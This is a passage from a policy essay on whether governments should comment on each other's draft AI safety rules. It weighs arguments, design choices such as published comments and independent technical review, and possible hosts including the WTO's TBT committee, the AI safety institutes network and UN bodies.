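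Governments already learn from each other without a comment process. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American state laws and bills on advanced AI, including ones in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, share core priorities with approaches abroad. A comment process would mainly improve the timing, because the evidence would arrive while drafters are still choosing the wording.

A request for more research might help justify a stricter limit, or just postpone one. Lam records that China, in a written comment on an American draft, recommended more research on the harm from metal air pollutants other than mercury so that the United States could improve its limits.

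The third argument is that regulators reason more carefully when foreigners will read the result. An Irish trade official urged the health department to take that kind of care with the alcohol labels. But critics can expose bad reasoning only if they know the subject, and China and the EU seem to have overlooked model weights when they argued about source code.

### The case that they would dilute them

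Very few states are home to developers of the most capable models, and those states have the most to say. In *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, Benifei (2026), the Italian member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the AI Act, describes how a small number of firms and jurisdictions dominate advanced chips, cloud computing and the leading models, and warns that governments can use such chokepoints as leverage. One letter from the US government could outweigh mild comments from a hundred importing states in favour of a strict rule. However, a comment process doesn't require regulators to decide by the number of comments, and the US government can send such a letter even without a comment process.

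The companies also know more than the governments. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026) reports that the United States increasingly depends on private firms to assess and control powerful AI. Even the US government might therefore rely on developers for the technical parts of a comment, and a small trade ministry would have few other sources.

Companies sometimes supply the whole text. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal AI law on 2 June 2026, one day after a White House order on advanced AI and in the same week that its chief executive met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). OpenAI put its name on the blueprint, so readers could allow for its interests. A foreign regulator couldn't do that if the same paragraphs arrived on a ministry's letterhead. Still, regulators would lose information they need if companies were excluded.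 An American trade association made a fair point when it told South Korea that a threshold based on computing power would miss efficient models.

Trade threats are the hardest problem, because a large country can comment formally and threaten at the same time, as China did over the EU's cybersecurity law. A comment process with no connection to tariffs, trade disputes or companies' rights to sue would at least not add to the pressure.

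Delay matters more for AI than for food labels, because several generations of models may come out in a year. Most measures in one bill before the US Congress would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider a very long wait. Adding a 60-day comment period would lengthen that wait by about a ninth, unless it ran while Congress was still debating the bill, in which case it would add no delay. A mandatory standstill would be riskier, because an opponent could use it to hold up a good rule without winning the argument.

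### Design choices

The process could accept only comments about whether a rule protects people. This limit would have kept out complaints that alcohol warnings were too burdensome, but not claims that the harm was small or the evidence weak, and companies could easily switch to those claims. It would also have kept out some useful objections, such as the EU's objection to South Africa's rotating warnings. A better version would let governments mention cost but require them to explain how their alternative would affect safety. Delegates who proposed education campaigns instead of food labels would then have had to show that such campaigns work.

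**Published comments and replies.** Publication is probably the most valuable choice, because it makes most of the others easier to check. However, governments may write more cautiously or save their most important points for a phone call. Regulators may also publish less evidence to avoid questions. Chinese officials have noticed that their more detailed drafts attract more foreign queries, according to Lam. The process could therefore require every draft to include a short statement of the danger, the evidence and the reason for choosing this rule, so that a regulator gains nothing by being vague.

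**Disclosure of industry authorship.** In the alcohol debates, delegates often made the same arguments as the industry but seldom mentioned the industry itself. A government could state on the first page of its comment which companies it consulted and whether any of them drafted the text. Officials could still paraphrase a company's brief without naming the company, but anyone could check published comments for sentences that also appear in companies' own submissions.

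**Independent technical review.** Reviewers could answer factual questions, such as whether a test detects the ability it is meant to detect, and leave the acceptable level of risk to governments. They might have corrected Mexico's claim about alcohol and cancer, for example. Independent reviewers would be hard to find, because many of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that make them. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) addresses a similar problem for the UN's scientific panel on AI. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. These rules would allow two experts from the same AI company, which may be too many for a body that reviews rules on that company.

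A comment process would include funds for poorer states. Their governments already take part in the WTO's notification system, but mainly by sending notices. In 2025, 17 African members submitted 46 percent of all notifications under the TBT Agreement, according to a WTO text that Business and Maritime West Africa reposted. Smaller developing countries hardly appear in the TBT committee's debates about digital rules. Travel grants would help delegates attend meetings, but delegates also need analysts who can read a 200-page draft on model testing. A shared office of analysts for, say, ten countries would be cheaper than ten separate teams. The office shouldn't depend on money from AI companies.

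In an emergency, a government should be able to adopt a rule first and take comments afterwards, as the TBT Agreement allows. It should not have to prove that the danger was unforeseeable, as the EU requires. To prevent abuse, an urgent rule could expire after a year unless the government had answered the comments on it. The EU makes a state wait again when it tightens a draft. For AI safety, it would make more sense to reopen comments when a government weakens a draft, so that the people who would lose protection hear about it in time.

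**The process would protect security-sensitive details.** Publishing some of the reasons for a rule would help attackers. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged immediate action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. A regulator could explain that a rule deals with models that can find cryptographic weaknesses, but not list the weaknesses. It could also publish a requirement to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and share the test questions only with evaluators it has vetted. Governments might overuse this exception to avoid awkward questions, so an outside reviewer with security clearance could check whether a government had withheld more than it needed to.

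### Proposals and possible hosts

The closest proposal comes from Benifei's discussion paper, written for a conference of parliamentarians alongside the WTO's ministerial meeting in Cameroon in March 2026. Benifei suggests that WTO members explore "enhanced notification and consultation practices" for major AI measures with cross-border effects, in whichever WTO body fits the measure. For example, rules on AI inside goods would go to the TBT committee, and rules on online services would go to the services council. Benifei also says that making national rules work together shouldn't become a way to lower protection, and that the WTO "is not an AI regulator". The paper doesn't set out deadlines or a duty to reply.

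*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) refers to proposals for a framework convention, a multinational AI consortium and coordinated pauses in development. A comment process would require much less of governments, so it would be easier for them to agree on, but also to ignore.

Four existing bodies could host one, at least in part:

| Possible host | Who takes part | Mandate | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
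| WTO's TBT committee | 166 governments | Product rules that may affect trade | Most duties on developers' conduct |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Science of measuring and testing advanced AI | No role in reviewing rules; China is absent |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments and other stakeholders | Discussion and sharing of good practice, outside military AI | No drafts, and at most two days a year |
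| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | A yearly summary of research, without prescriptions | No review of particular drafts |

The WTO already has a process that governments could use to comment on each other's draft AI rules. Members sent a record 5,206 notifications under the Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) Agreement in 2025, and the TBT committee held a thematic session that covered AI. *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), a report by the WTO secretariat that doesn't commit the members, argues that the organisation's role as a forum suits AI particularly well. The report focuses mainly on the risk that countries' AI rules will diverge and hold back trade. That is a good reason to compare rules, but it gives governments little reason to strengthen them.

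WTO members could also start without amending a treaty. In February 2026 they considered a voluntary pilot for sharing more information about climate measures, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *WTO members consider enhanced transparency on trade and climate measures* (2026). By June they had launched a transparency initiative, as World Trade Scanner's *WTO Members Launch New Trade and Climate Transparency Initiative* reports. A similar pilot for AI could cover developers' conduct as well as products, because members would not first have to settle which agreement applies. Switzerland and other members have separately proposed a Committee on Digital Trade, according to MLex's *WTO to consider digital trade committee proposal amid electronic transmissions vote* (2026). It could suit AI services better than a committee that deals with goods, but trade ministries would normally represent members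 there, as they do in the existing committees.

The network of AI safety institutes has technical expertise because its members employ people who test advanced models. It was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its mission statement set out plans for members to work together on research, testing and guidance. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name reflects a narrower focus on measurement. In July 2026 the network published a best-practice document for outside evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026), and its members met in Seoul that summer (UK AISI, 2026).

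The institutes could say whether the tests in a draft rule would work, which is close to what they already do. They are less suited to judging how strict the rule should be, because they belong to governments. NIST, which houses the American institute, has announced that the institute will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Kenya is the network's only African member, and most countries that only use advanced AI would need another way to comment.

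The UN offers the widest access. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, and the second will take place in New York in May 2027, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. But even if the delegations had spent two eight-hour days only on national statements, each would have had about six minutes. The co-chairs named four areas of emerging agreement, and a process for commenting on draft rules isn't one of them. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the four areas concern AI's promise and risks, the divide between rich and poor countries, human rights, and the need for cooperation.

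There is still some room to add a comment process. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must consult governments on priority areas for international AI governance, and the UN General Assembly may revise the mandates of the Dialogue and the panel during a review in its session starting in September 2027. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, see the Dialogue as a rare opportunity at a time when governments have fewer and fewer other ways to cooperate. Under its present terms, the panel could write a short brief on, for instance, how well tests for dangerous abilities work, and governments could cite it in comments they submit elsewhere.

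Dividing the work among existing bodies looks more realistic than creating a single new one. Governments could publish drafts through the WTO's existing website, ask the institutes about the tests, and let health, security or technology ministries write the comments. China and the United States might not cooperate, even though both belong to the WTO and the UN. In October 2026, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

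### States that propose no rule

In the model, a rule costs Estmark 7 billion euros but saves its own people only 4 billion, so Estmark may not propose one. Foreign governments would then have no draft to comment on in the situation where their comments would do the most good.

The United States, home to many of the leading developers, has come close to this. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the government's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). An order in June had asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most capable models before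 release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). These measures may protect people in other countries, but they aren't product rules, so the TBT Agreement gave foreign governments no right to see them in draft.

By December 2026, the United States had three serious federal AI proposals, according to Hashim and colleagues, though none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve. Foreign governments can write to Congress about these bills, but Congress doesn't have to answer. If one passes, the regulator will have to write detailed rules. American agencies normally have to accept public comments on such rules, including from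 abroad, and respond to the important ones.

If a state still proposes no rules, a comment process would need to give other states a right to ask it questions. The WTO committee discusses rules that governments failed to notify, but in those cases a rule exists. Under the Espoo Convention, a country that fears harm from a project can request information even if the host country hasn't notified it. An importing state could similarly ask a developer state what it requires of companies that hold dangerous models, and why it considers that enough. The developer state could refuse to answer, just as Belarus left many of Lithuania's questions unanswered for years. If the refusal were public, importing states would at least know which dangers they had to regulate themselves.
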